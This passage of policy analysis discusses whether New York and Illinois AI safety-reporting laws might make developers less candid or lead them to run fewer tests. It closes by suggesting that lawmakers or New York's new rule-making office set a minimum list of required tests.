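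The most serious objection to these laws is that they may make companies less honest. A lawyer who expected OpenAI's admission about GPT-6.2 and jailbreaks to be used in a lawsuit might have removed it. New York and Illinois bar private lawsuits over violations of their reporting laws, but this doesn't prevent an admission from being used as evidence in other cases. Developers might also run fewer tests, since they can't be required to report results they don't have.

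The existing laws are probably too weak to discourage much testing. They punish misleading statements and missing documents, not bad results, and a company that reports in good faith has a defence. Companies also have less reason to avoid tests they have promised in their frameworks, because skipping one could break the law. But a company can rewrite its framework to promise less, as long as it publishes its reasons. The simplest fix would be for legislators to name a minimum set of tests, which none of the state laws does. Someone would have to update the list as tests became too easy, and New York's new office, which can make rules, is better placed to do that than a legislature.
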